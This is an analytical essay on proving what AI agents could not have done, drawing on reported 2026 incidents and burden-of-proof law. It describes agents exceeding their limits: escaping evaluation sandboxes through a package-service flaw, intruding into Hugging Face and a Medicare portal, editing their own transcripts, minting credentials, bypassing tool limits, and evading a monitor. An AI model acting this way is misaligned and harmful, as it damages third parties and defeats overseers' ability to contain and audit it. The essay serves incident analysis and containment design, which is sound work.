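# Who should have to prove what an AI agent could not have done

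## What is left unknown after an AI agent incident

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, calling tools or navigating websites. Its deployer is whoever starts it and decides its permissions, and its provider is the company that makes the agent or the model behind it. If a hospital rents a booking agent from a software firm, the hospital is the deployer and the firm is the provider, while a company that tests its own model is both.

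When an AI agent acts outside its instructions, the people it may have harmed want to know what it did. The answer has to come mostly from logs. A log is a record, made as events happen, of what an agent or a system did, such as the commands an agent issued or the requests that reached a server. Logs have gaps, and the person who needs them may not be the one who has them. Containment, meaning technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, such as narrow permissions and blocked network routes, can make up for some of the gaps. An investigator who can show that a limit held may rule out everything beyond it without reading any logs.

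Sometimes the limit on an agent fails and the logs are incomplete as well. This happened in two incidents in 2026, both involving agents run by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Much about both incidents became known afterwards, but not everything.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish and download. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had got into part of its production infrastructure, the machines that run its live service. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know which model drove it.

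According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company did not yet know that the agents were its own when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It did so as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert from its own monitoring led staff to odd behaviour by agents in a security test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files those agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigators had come across the same account. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

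The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. That left containment as the main protection. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct route to the internet, and got the software they needed through an internal service. They escaped through that service and searched for material that would help them pass the test.

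OpenAI stresses that none of this happened in its commercial products, but it was still the deployer because it started the agents and set their permissions. The commentator Dubach makes the same point in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writing that "an evaluation that can reach production is already a deployment".

Most of what the public learned in July came from the victim, Hugging Face, which published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for roughly the last two and a half of those days. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that OpenAI added seven bullet points to the record that week, though it had also contributed to Hugging Face's report.

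The figure of 17,600 counts the actions that Hugging Face was "able to recover". *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), reprints the passage that explains how. The agents had used a computing environment belonging to neither company as a base. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved "some of the agent logs" from that environment and matched them against its own platform logs. The best public account of what OpenAI's agents had done therefore rested on partial records from a third party's sandbox. Without those records, Hugging Face would have had only its own platform logs and whatever OpenAI chose to supply. Because the recovered logs were incomplete, 17,600 is a minimum, and Hugging Face's method gives no maximum.

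Access to the deployer's own records filled some gaps but not all of them. Hugging Face, in the summary of its timeline, had referred to "the agent", in the singular. Three researchers working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. It also acknowledges that a small fraction of the activity was missing from the data and that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts.

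Both companies also recorded signs of trouble before they understood what they meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts about its agents on 27 June and 5 July. Staff looked into both, took a compromised service offline after the second, and resumed the security tests on 7 July. At Hugging Face, several layers of security software registered the intrusion, but according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, nobody connected the signals during the attack.

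In its first notice, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It said it had verified that its published software was clean and was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. Eleven days later, it reported that the agents had accessed customer content in five datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and had read some operational records of search queries. They had also read an internal database but not written to it, and Hugging Face used network logs to rule out bulk copying. The agents had gained the ability to change source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had reached its users.

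Some of these findings are better supported than others. Hugging Face checked a published software package by comparing its digest, a kind of fingerprint computed from the contents, with the one it expected. A match shows that the package was not altered, even if the logs are incomplete. The finding about the database is weaker. Dubach notes that Hugging Face found no database writes from the nodes (machines in a cluster) it examined, and that this finding covers only those nodes. He also points out that the absence of bulk extraction in the logs investigators reviewed does not mean that no data was taken.

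OpenAI's own report could be more specific on some points. It counted 41 Hugging Face production workers on which OpenAI's agents had run code, and four private code repositories that they had downloaded. But its confidence also varied. It stated that there was "no impact" on OpenAI's customers' data. The agents had also used someone's account on an outside service, which the report does not name, to store files, and there it said only that the investigation "has not identified evidence" of harm beyond the use of the account. This is roughly what one would expect if a company can see much more of its own systems than of other people's. The agents used four such accounts, each on a different outside service. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners, some of whom would probably not have found out otherwise.

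### The rebuild

The agents had left pieces of code from the security test scattered across Hugging Face's systems. The code was harmless there, but it resembled real attack code because the test is about breaking into software. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training institute, reports that the responders could not distinguish it from real rootkits, malicious programs that hide in a system and keep control of it for an attacker. They therefore rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

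Lee co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), for which the response team gave a firsthand account, so he was well placed to know. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July mentions a smaller job, rebuilding "the compromised nodes". The larger figure comes from Lee, who does not say what the work cost.

The rebuild was a reasonable response. In its press release on the post-mortem, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, recommends that others also prefer rebuilding from images known to be good over reconstructing steps that may never have happened. An agent can leave behind a lot of material that looks like evidence but isn't. Sorting through it takes time, and one mistake can leave an intruder in place. OpenAI also rebuilt compromised systems of its own, even though it had far better records of its agents.

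Still, some of what Hugging Face replaced was probably fine, and the company paid to replace it only to be certain. Hugging Face, which had not started the agents, could have skipped part of the work if it had had better information about what they had left and where.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the government agency that administers Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, runs a web portal where anyone can download statistics on the scheme. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into parts of the portal that were not public. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending.

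Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, though it was already early morning on 19 June in Canberra. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the episode by 12 August, after a retrospective review spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Agency staff found the message a day later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

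In July the victim noticed the intrusion and the deployer did not, but in this case the deployer informed Services Australia. The agency started looking almost three months after the events, and what it could still find for itself depended on what its server had recorded in June and how much of that record it had kept.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) recorded on 24 September that the two sides agree on the question that matters most to the public: there is no evidence that the agent reached personal Medicare or patient records. This is reassuring, and it fits the site's purpose of publishing aggregate figures. But forensic work was still going on when both sides said this, so their agreement covers only what investigators had found by then.

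Albanese and OpenAI appeared to disagree about whether the agent had changed anything. Albanese, who called the incident a "hack", said that the agent had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but not writing files. On 24 September, there seemed to be only these two accounts to go on.

The email of 10 September narrows the dispute considerably. OpenAI told the agency that the model was able to "create and read back a small test file on the server". OpenAI had therefore privately reported a written file two weeks before Albanese spoke, and the discrepancy was between its email and its published account. It is still unknown whether the agent wrote anything else. The email reported no evidence that the model had deleted data or "established ongoing access", and OpenAI offered to share supporting evidence.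 A small test file does no damage, but it shows that the agent could write to the server, so the assurance that it wrote nothing worse depends on how complete somebody's records are.

The government responded with a taskforce and a "rapid review" by its agencies, and the incident has strengthened its case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. The tabled correspondence helps establish who knew what and when, but a patient who wants to know what the agent could have reached in June needs a different kind of document.

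### When the record runs out

OpenAI was both provider and deployer in the two incidents. It had the models, the transcripts of their runs and the settings of the environments they ran in, and it could afford to bring in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check key findings in the Hugging Face investigation. Most deployers use someone else's model. When their agent does something it shouldn't, the deployer may have the permissions and the logs of its own systems, while the provider has the record of what the model read and wrote. The person affected may have neither. The problem will therefore usually be harder in this respect than the two incidents suggest. They also make it look harder than usual in one way, because OpenAI had removed safeguards from very capable models and, in July, ran hundreds of them for days. That left much more to rule out than there would be with a booking agent that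 had access to one hospital calendar.

When an incident leaves questions unanswered, someone bears the loss. Hugging Face rebuilt machines that may not have been compromised. Australians whose records Medicare holds have been told there is no evidence of harm, but they cannot check this. The law can leave the loss with the party who may have been harmed and cannot prove it. Or it can move the loss to the deployer by requiring it to show which harmful actions its agent could not have taken, and treating it as if the agent had taken the rest.

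## "Did not", "no sign that it did" and "could not have"

Suppose a customer asks whether an agent opened her file. The deployer might answer that it did not, that there is no sign that it did, or that it could not have. All three answers sound reassuring, but they are different claims and need different evidence.

"No sign that it did" means that someone searched certain records and found no trace of the action. A deployer that kept no records can also truthfully say it has seen no sign of the action, so how strong this evidence is depends on how much of the agent's activity the records cover and how likely the search was to find the action if it was there.

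"Did not" is a claim about the event itself. To support it with records, the deployer needs records that it has reason to trust and that would show the action if it had happened, at any time the agent was running and by any route it could have used. Sometimes an investigator can instead inspect the item the agent might have changed, as Hugging Face did with a published software package. But this only works for changes. A file looks the same after someone has read or copied it, so a deployer usually needs access records to support a claim that its agent did neither.

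"Could not have" is a claim about the agent's limits. An agent's reachable actions are all the actions that its permissions, credentials (such as passwords and access keys), network routes and running time allowed. If opening the file was not among them, the agent could not have opened it. To justify this claim, the deployer needs a bound, which is a supported statement that the agent's actions stayed within a stated set. A bound can be sound even if nobody knows what the agent did within that set.

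If the agent could not have opened the file, then it did not, and if it did not, an accurate search should find no sign that it did. But even an accurate search may find no sign when the agent did open the file, and an agent that did not open the file might still have been able to.

### How companies word their findings

Incident reports mix these claims, sometimes within a paragraph. Anthropic reviewed its own security tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. The table sorts statements from that report, and from two reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, by what their wording claims.

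| Statement | Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces | No sign | Whether tampering would have left a trace in what investigators had examined by 16 July |
| OpenAI: "no evidence" that other test runs used a software image an agent had swapped for a trusted one | No sign | Whether OpenAI's systems record each use of an image |
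| Hugging Face: published software "verified clean" | Did not (alter) | A comparison with copies known to be good |
| Anthropic: Claude did not "exfiltrate itself", meaning copy itself out | Did not | Complete and accurate transcripts of the runs |
| OpenAI: "no impact" on its customers' data | Did not | Complete records, or a barrier between the test systems and that data |
| Anthropic: the tests' infrastructure has "no access" to its sensitive internal systems or customer data | Could not have | Whether the separation held |

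The only "could not have" in the table is about Anthropic's own systems and customers. Anthropic could not say the same about everyone else, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. I doubt this is unusual, since a company has the most reason to build barriers around what it owns.

Some statements combine an action with a state of mind. The same sentence that says Claude did not copy itself out also says it did not "deliberately" try to escape its test environment. A transcript can settle whether a model took an action, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model believed. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

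The scope of a search also limits what it can show. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of recent internal tests "found no examples" of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach things it shouldn't. But the July incidents happened in an outside partner's environment, which this finding does not cover.

The wording can also understate the evidence, because a cautious investigator with excellent logs may still write "no evidence". A reader therefore needs to know which records the investigator searched before deciding how much to trust the phrase.

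### What silence in a log is worth

To calculate how much the log's coverage matters, let p be the probability, before anyone checks the log, that the agent opened a certain file. Let c be the probability that the log would show the opening if it happened. Assume the log contains no false entries.

The log can be silent because the agent opened the file and the log missed it, which has probability p(1 − c), or because the agent never opened the file, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that the agent opened the file although no log shows it is therefore

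p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If there are a thousand files and p is 0.3, the agent opened about 300 of them. With c at 0.9, the log records 270 of those openings and misses 30. It has no entry for 730 files, so the chance that the agent opened a given one of these is 30 in 730, or about 4%. With c at 0.5, the chance is 150 in 850, or about 18%. With c at zero, it is still 30%, the same as before checking the log, because the log would be empty whether or not the agent opened the file.

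Neither number is easy to get. The value of p depends on what the agent was trying to do and whether the file would have helped, and the deployer and the customer will probably disagree about it. The value of c is easier to investigate, because the deployer can open some test files and count how many of the openings appear in the log.

However, c is the chance that the system records the opening, the entry survives, and the search finds it. If the chances of these three steps are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.8, then c is only about 0.72, and finding no entry still leaves an 11% chance that the agent opened the file.

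Survival is a particular problem with agents. Agents had made small changes to parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed after the Hugging Face intrusion. If an agent can edit a log, the log is least reliable for the actions the agent has reason to hide, so a value of c measured on ordinary activity will be too high.

Finding no bulk copying in a log is strong evidence that none happened if the log's gaps are scattered, but weak evidence if they come from an outage. Suppose the customer worries that the agent copied a batch of ten files, with p at 0.3 and c at 0.5 as before. If the log misses each opening independently, it will miss all ten only once in 1,024 times, so finding no record of them lowers the probability that the agent copied the batch to about 0.04%. But if the log was switched off half the time and the agent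 copied everything in one go, finding no record lowers the probability only to 18%, the same as for a single file.

### What the logs should contain

Existing databases of AI incidents rely mostly on public information, so they usually lack an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its browsing history. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need the agent's activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

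They aim to find causes. If an agent sends private data to a stranger, for example, it may have followed instructions hidden in a web page, or it may have misunderstood its user. The prompts, the pages it read and its reasoning can help distinguish these explanations.

Information about an agent's tools matters more for ruling out other harm than for explaining known harm. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made changes until the machine was unusable. A list of its commands would help explain the damage. To find out what else it could have damaged, an investigator would need to know which accounts and machines its access covered.

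Dubach recommends recording the model's actions, tool calls, identity events (such as logins) and network events "on one clock". An investigator can then work out which credentials were valid at the moment of a suspicious request. I would also record attempts that a system refused, because they show where a limit held, and number the entries in order, so that a deleted entry leaves a visible gap.

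### What can support a bound

In the formula above, better logs raise c, while a bound lowers p. If the agent could not have reached the file, p is zero, so the answer is zero however bad the logs are.

Suppose a company with 40,000 customers uses a support agent to answer one customer's billing question. The agent runs for 20 minutes. Afterwards the company discovers that the agent made searches nobody had asked for, and that the log of the run is incomplete.

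Suppose first that the agent's credential opens every customer record. If the database returns at most ten records a second, the agent's running time limits it to 12,000 records. Those could be any 12,000, so the company cannot show that any particular customer's record went unread. If the database keeps its own count of reads under each credential, and the count is 14, the agent read at most 14 records. That limit is much lower, but all 40,000 customers may still wonder whether their record was one of them.

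Now suppose the credential opens only the record of the customer who asked the question, and expires when the case is closed. The company can then rule out the other 39,999 records without reading the agent's log, and only has to find out what the agent did with one.

For this to work, the database itself has to enforce the restriction. Telling the agent to look at only one record would not be a bound, because the agent might not follow the instruction. The agent must also be unable to get a better credential. If it can request one for any customer, or find an old one in a shared folder, it could access all 40,000 records again. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI reports that one of its agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset.

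Narrow permissions held at some points in July. One agent took temporary credentials from a Hugging Face machine and could use them to read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one stored object that contained 136 keys. These refusals show that a limit worked where the agents tried it, but the agents may have found another way in.

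Expiry dates limit when an agent could have acted. If its only credential stopped working on Monday, it could not have used that credential on Tuesday. But this limit holds only if the agent cannot make new credentials. On 19 July, agents in a later OpenAI test found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used it to create a new administrator credential. Revoking the old credentials could not have prevented this while the key still worked.

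Blocked network routes limit where an agent could have sent data or requests. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also asks outside testers to allow connections only to the model unless a test needs the internet, to keep access keys outside the test environment, and to check the setup before every evaluation. Blocking traffic at the network is generally better than restricting a single tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

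An agent has more difficulty hiding what it did if it cannot write to the logs, although the logs do not restrict what it can do. Logs kept by systems the agent has to go through, such as a database or mail server, are useful for the same reason. If the agent can reach a customer's record only through a database that logs every request, the log can show that the agent did not read the record, even if the agent's own transcript is lost.

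The receiving side's records can also help third parties. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. A firm that knows it installed nothing from PyPI during that time can be fairly confident, without seeing Anthropic's records, that it did not get the package from PyPI.

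### Every bound has conditions

Saying that an agent "could not have" done something always assumes that the limits on it worked. At OpenAI in July, they failed. The company had blocked one set of flaws in its internal package service before it resumed testing on 7 July. Two days later, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet. Network controls blocked it, but it then got out through another, previously unknown flaw in the same package service.

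A careful engineer could have listed the agents' permissions, credentials and network routes on 7 July and concluded that the agents could not reach Hugging Face. Even if the list had been accurate, the conclusion would have been wrong, because the unknown flaw let the agents do more than their listed access allowed.

Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the partner's environment was connected to the internet until they looked in July. The earliest incident Anthropic later found there dates from January. If someone had asked during those roughly six months whether Claude could have reached the internet from those tests, both companies would presumably have said no in good faith.

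The formula also covers this case. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a limit failed and, if it failed, a 30% chance that the agent opened the file. Then p is 0.6%, and without logs it stays there. This is much lower than the 4% from a log that catches nine openings in ten when there is no limit. With both the limit and the log, the result would be about 0.06%, but only if they fail independently. Often they won't, since an agent that breaks through a limit may gain control of the machine that keeps the log.

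How likely a limit is to fail also depends on the agent. A sandbox with a flaw that takes rare skill to find might hold a simple booking agent but not a research model that is very good at breaking into software. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to have a model try to escape, under close supervision, before they begin evaluating it.

A failed escape attempt is also only a "no sign" finding, because someone looked for a flaw and did not find one. I still think testing the limits is better for a deployer than searching the logs afterwards. The deployer can test before anything goes wrong, repeat the tests, and rely on the results for many runs, without having to trust a transcript that the agent may have changed. But a flaw found later can undo a bound. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, the developer of the package software, and any other company that relied on the same software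 to contain an agent would have had good reason to check its earlier conclusions.

Nobody can prove that a system has no undiscovered flaws. A deployer can show that the limits were in place at the time, that someone competent had tested them, and that records at the boundary contain no sign of a breach. Whoever sets the rule has to decide how much of this should be enough.

### What it costs to search afterwards

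Without a bound on what an agent could have done, the deployer has to search for what it did. Anthropic began on 23 July with 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The search was possible because the transcripts existed. But Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, so the absence of complaints had been very weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

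The first search was also incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered this in August while gathering material for METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its security red team (staff who attack systems to test them), many other evaluations, training environments, logs of subagents (agents that other agents start) and further sources. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need more than 750 years of full-time work to review them. Ten minutes is optimistic, since the runs behind the four incidents each lasted between 10 and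 34 hours.

The search found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". This is a "no sign" finding with unusually wide coverage, and I take it as good evidence that Anthropic's own testing and training produced few, if any, other break-ins of this kind. It does not establish "did not". Finding all four again is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

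There is also some reason to doubt the reviewer. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, also based on Claude, on the run that produced the malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model in that run had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large scan also relied on Claude's judgement, so it may have had the same weakness.

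A month later, Anthropic described more unintended actions. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. The company considers these actions much less severe, so they do not contradict the September finding. Its statement that they had minimal real-world impact covers only the cases it had "identified to date".

A much smaller review can be expensive too. METR's investigation at OpenAI examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, some of it for experiments. The investigators still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

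Some of this work is avoidable. A complete record of outbound connections, kept where the agent could not change it, would have shown which of Anthropic's test runs had reached the internet. The company could then have set the others aside without using a model to interpret what another model had written.

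## Burdens of proof and presumptions

An investigation may leave a customer with only a probability. In the earlier example, the log recorded half of what the agent opened and had no entry for her file, which left an 18% chance that the agent had opened it. If she sues, the court has to find either that the agent opened the file or that it didn't, and will not normally award her 18% of her loss. The result may therefore depend on who had to prove what.

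### Two burdens and a standard

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two things, as Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out in the US Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for a court to decide it. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing on the point if the court remains unconvinced.

A customer who claims that a company's AI agent opened her record would usually start with both the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuading the court. If her only evidence is that the company uses AI agents, a judge can dismiss her claim without hearing from the company. If she can show that an agent went outside its instructions while it had a credential that could open her record, she has probably produced enough for the claim to go ahead. She still loses if the court thinks the agent did not open her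 record.

The burden of production can move back and forth during a case. Once one side's evidence is strong enough to win if unanswered, the other side has to produce evidence of its own. The burden of persuasion normally stays with the same side throughout and matters only at the end.

The standard of proof is how convinced the court has to be. In most civil cases, the party with the burden of persuasion has to show that its account is more likely than not, which most people read as a probability above 50%. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence on some civil questions, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Neither standard has an official number, but both are well above 50%.

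### Why the claimant usually has to prove the case

Edward Cleary, an American law professor, argued in *Presuming and Pleading* (1959) that courts assign burdens of proof for reasons of policy, fairness and probability. When an AI agent may have done harm, these reasons don't all favour the same side.

By default, whoever asks a court to act should justify the request, because otherwise anyone could force anyone else to disprove an accusation. In the earlier example, a company had 40,000 customers and its support agent read at most 14 records. If the company had to disprove each claim, all 40,000 could sue, and at least 39,986 of them would have lost nothing.

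It is often fairer to put the burden of proof on the deployer than on the customer, because the deployer has more of the records and can more easily get the rest from the provider. The customer may not even know which model the agent ran on.

A court can save effort by assuming what is usually true and leaving the other side to show the exception. This tends to favour the deployer, because most agents never open most of the files they could open. But that pattern is weaker evidence once an agent has started going through files unrelated to its task, because its run is no longer typical.

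Policy includes the question of which mistake is worse. Suppose that wrongly turning away a customer whose file the agent opened is k times as bad as wrongly charging a deployer whose agent did not open it. Let q be the probability that the agent opened the file. Charging the deployer then has an expected cost of 1 − q, and turning the customer away has an expected cost of kq. Charging the deployer is better when kq is greater than 1 − q, which means when

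q > 1 / (1 + k)

If both mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which makes k one tenth and the threshold about 91%. For the customer with an 18% chance (150 in 850), the deployer should pay only if k is above about 4.7. Some people would put k that high for psychiatric notes, but few would for a gym booking.

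Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor, argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that this sort of calculation leaves out how a standard of proof affects what people do before anyone goes to court. The standard deters harmful acts and sometimes harmless ones. The best threshold could therefore be far from the one that minimises the harm from mistakes at trial.

The formula also leaves out how much evidence went into q. One deployer may arrive at 18% after checking every record that exists, and another after looking for an hour and giving up. In *The Burdens of Proof* (2016), Dale Nance separates the question of how far the evidence favours one side from the question of whether the court has seen as much of it as the parties could reasonably have provided. He sees the burden of production largely as a way to deal with the second. This seems right for agents, since a deployer that stops searching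 early should not benefit from the resulting uncertainty.

### Can a deployer prove a negative?

A deployer may object that nobody should have to prove a negative. The idea goes back at least to the Roman jurist Paulus, who wrote that the person who asserts something must prove it, not the person who denies it.

"No one has to prove a negative" cannot be a general rule, because the same fact can often be worded positively or negatively. "The agent stayed within its permissions" means the same as "the agent did not exceed its permissions". Claimants also often have to prove negatives. For example, someone who sues over a careless repair has to show that the mechanic did not take reasonable care.

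Some negatives are hard to prove because there are too many places to look. Nobody can show that no copy of a file exists anywhere on the internet, but an examiner can make a good case that there is none on a particular laptop. An alibi avoids the search. If a woman was in Perth when someone robbed a bank in Sydney, she was not the robber, whatever she was doing in Perth.

A limit on an agent's permissions can work like an alibi. If an agent's only credential opened one of 40,000 records, evidence of that limit can prove that the agent did not open the other 39,999. The objection that negatives are hard to prove therefore has less force for a deployer than for most defendants, because the deployer chose the permissions before anything went wrong. It has more force once data has left the deployer's control. If an agent posted a file on a public website for an hour, the deployer may never be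 able to show that nobody copied it.

The customer's claim is positive, and a single log entry could prove it. That doesn't help her if she can't see the log.

### Schaffer v. Weast

Brian Schaffer, who had learning disabilities, had struggled at a private school in Maryland. In 1997 his parents asked the county school district for a place, and it offered him one at either of two middle schools. American law requires school districts to write a plan for each disabled child and lets parents challenge it at a hearing. The Schaffers thought Brian needed smaller classes, so they challenged the plan and asked the district to pay for another private school.

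This case is a clear example of the burden of persuasion deciding the outcome. The statute did not say who had the burden, and the hearing judge put it on the parents and ruled for the county. After a federal court moved the burden to the county, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.

An appeal court put the burden back on the parents, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision six to two. O'Connor began from the ordinary rule that claimants must prove their claims. Courts make exceptions, for example when a defendant relies on an exemption, but they very rarely put the whole burden of persuasion on the defendant from the start.

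She thought the parents' "most plausible" argument was that a litigant should not have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. She answered that Congress had already dealt with this problem. Parents could see all the school's records on their child and could get an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's. They could also recover their lawyers' fees if they won. She also doubted that moving the burden would be worth the money. A hearing already cost a school between $8,000 and $12,000, and Congress had not said that schools should spend more on litigation.

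Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have put the burden on the school district because it had better access to information, had more expertise, and was legally required to offer each child a suitable plan. She rejected O'Connor's point about money because any extra spending on a child's plan goes toward the child's education. She also noted that the county offered Brian a plan that met his needs only after the federal court gave it the burden. This is only one case, but it suggests that a burden of proof can affect what an organisation does long before a judge has to decide a case in which the evidence is evenly balanced.

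O'Connor's argument is a poor fit for most people affected by an AI agent. Someone who suspects that another company's agent read her file can rarely count on seeing all the records, getting a publicly funded expert and recovering her legal costs. If she had all three, O'Connor's reasoning would support leaving the burden of proof with her. Ginsburg's argument doesn't fit perfectly either, because the school district owed Brian a plan, while a deployer may never have heard of the people whose systems its agent enters.

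Justice Stephen Breyer, who also dissented, would have left the choice to the states, several of which had already put the burden on school districts. He thought the question fairly minor, because parties usually bring plenty of evidence and judges are willing to decide close cases. Brian's hearing had ten witnesses and more than fifty exhibits.

### What a presumption does

A legislature that wants to help claimants can use a presumption instead of openly moving the burden of persuasion. Under a presumption, a court takes one fact as true once a party proves another, unless the opposing party rebuts it. For example, if a sender proves that she addressed and posted a letter correctly, a court will presume that it arrived. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, calls presumptions a starting point and argues that courts could not operate properly without them.

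Suppose the law presumed that an agent opened a file whenever the customer could show that the agent had acted outside its instructions and that its credential opened the file. What would the deployer have to do to rebut that presumption?

In his *Preliminary Treatise on Evidence at the Common Law* (1898), James Bradley Thayer argued that a presumption only requires the other side to produce evidence. Once the deployer has produced enough for a reasonable person to find that the agent did not open the file, the presumption disappears, and the customer has to persuade the court that it did. Edmund Morgan, a Harvard law professor writing in the 1930s, thought that this gave presumptions too little effect. In his view, a presumption shifts the burden of persuasion to the deployer, who has to convince the court that the agent did not open the file.

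The difference matters if the deployer's evidence is easy to produce. It might send an engineer to testify that the agent never touched the file. If the court finds him evasive, Morgan's presumption still stands because the deployer has not rebutted it. Thayer's disappeared when the engineer testified, because a reasonable person could have believed him, so the customer must rely on whatever other evidence she has.

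American federal courts mostly follow Thayer. The Supreme Court's draft of Federal Rule of Evidence 301 followed Morgan, but Congress changed it before enacting the rule in 1975. Under Rule 301, a presumption in a civil case shifts the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion, unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise. A statute about AI agents could therefore give a presumption either effect. If it followed Thayer, it would need to specify which records a deployer must produce. Otherwise, an engineer's confident testimony might be enough to meet the burden of production.

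### When the accident is the evidence

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man walking past. The trial court rejected his claim because he had no evidence of what the warehouse workers had done wrong. The Court of Exchequer disagreed, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. The judges thought it absurd to make an injured passer-by call witnesses from inside the building, and left it to the flour dealer to give any innocent explanation.

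Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer carelessness from an accident if accidents of that kind rarely happen without it and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. In most American states, this inference is optional. The claimant meets the burden of production but still has to persuade the court.

The California Supreme Court went further in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with pain in his shoulder, and later lost much of its use. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him, or how. The court allowed the inference of negligence against everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments, and expected them to explain themselves. At the second trial, those who had been in the room testified to seeing nothing that could have caused the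 injury. The judge held the defendants liable anyway, and an appeal court agreed. The ruling compensated Ybarra but did not produce an explanation, and it probably made some defendants pay who had done nothing wrong.

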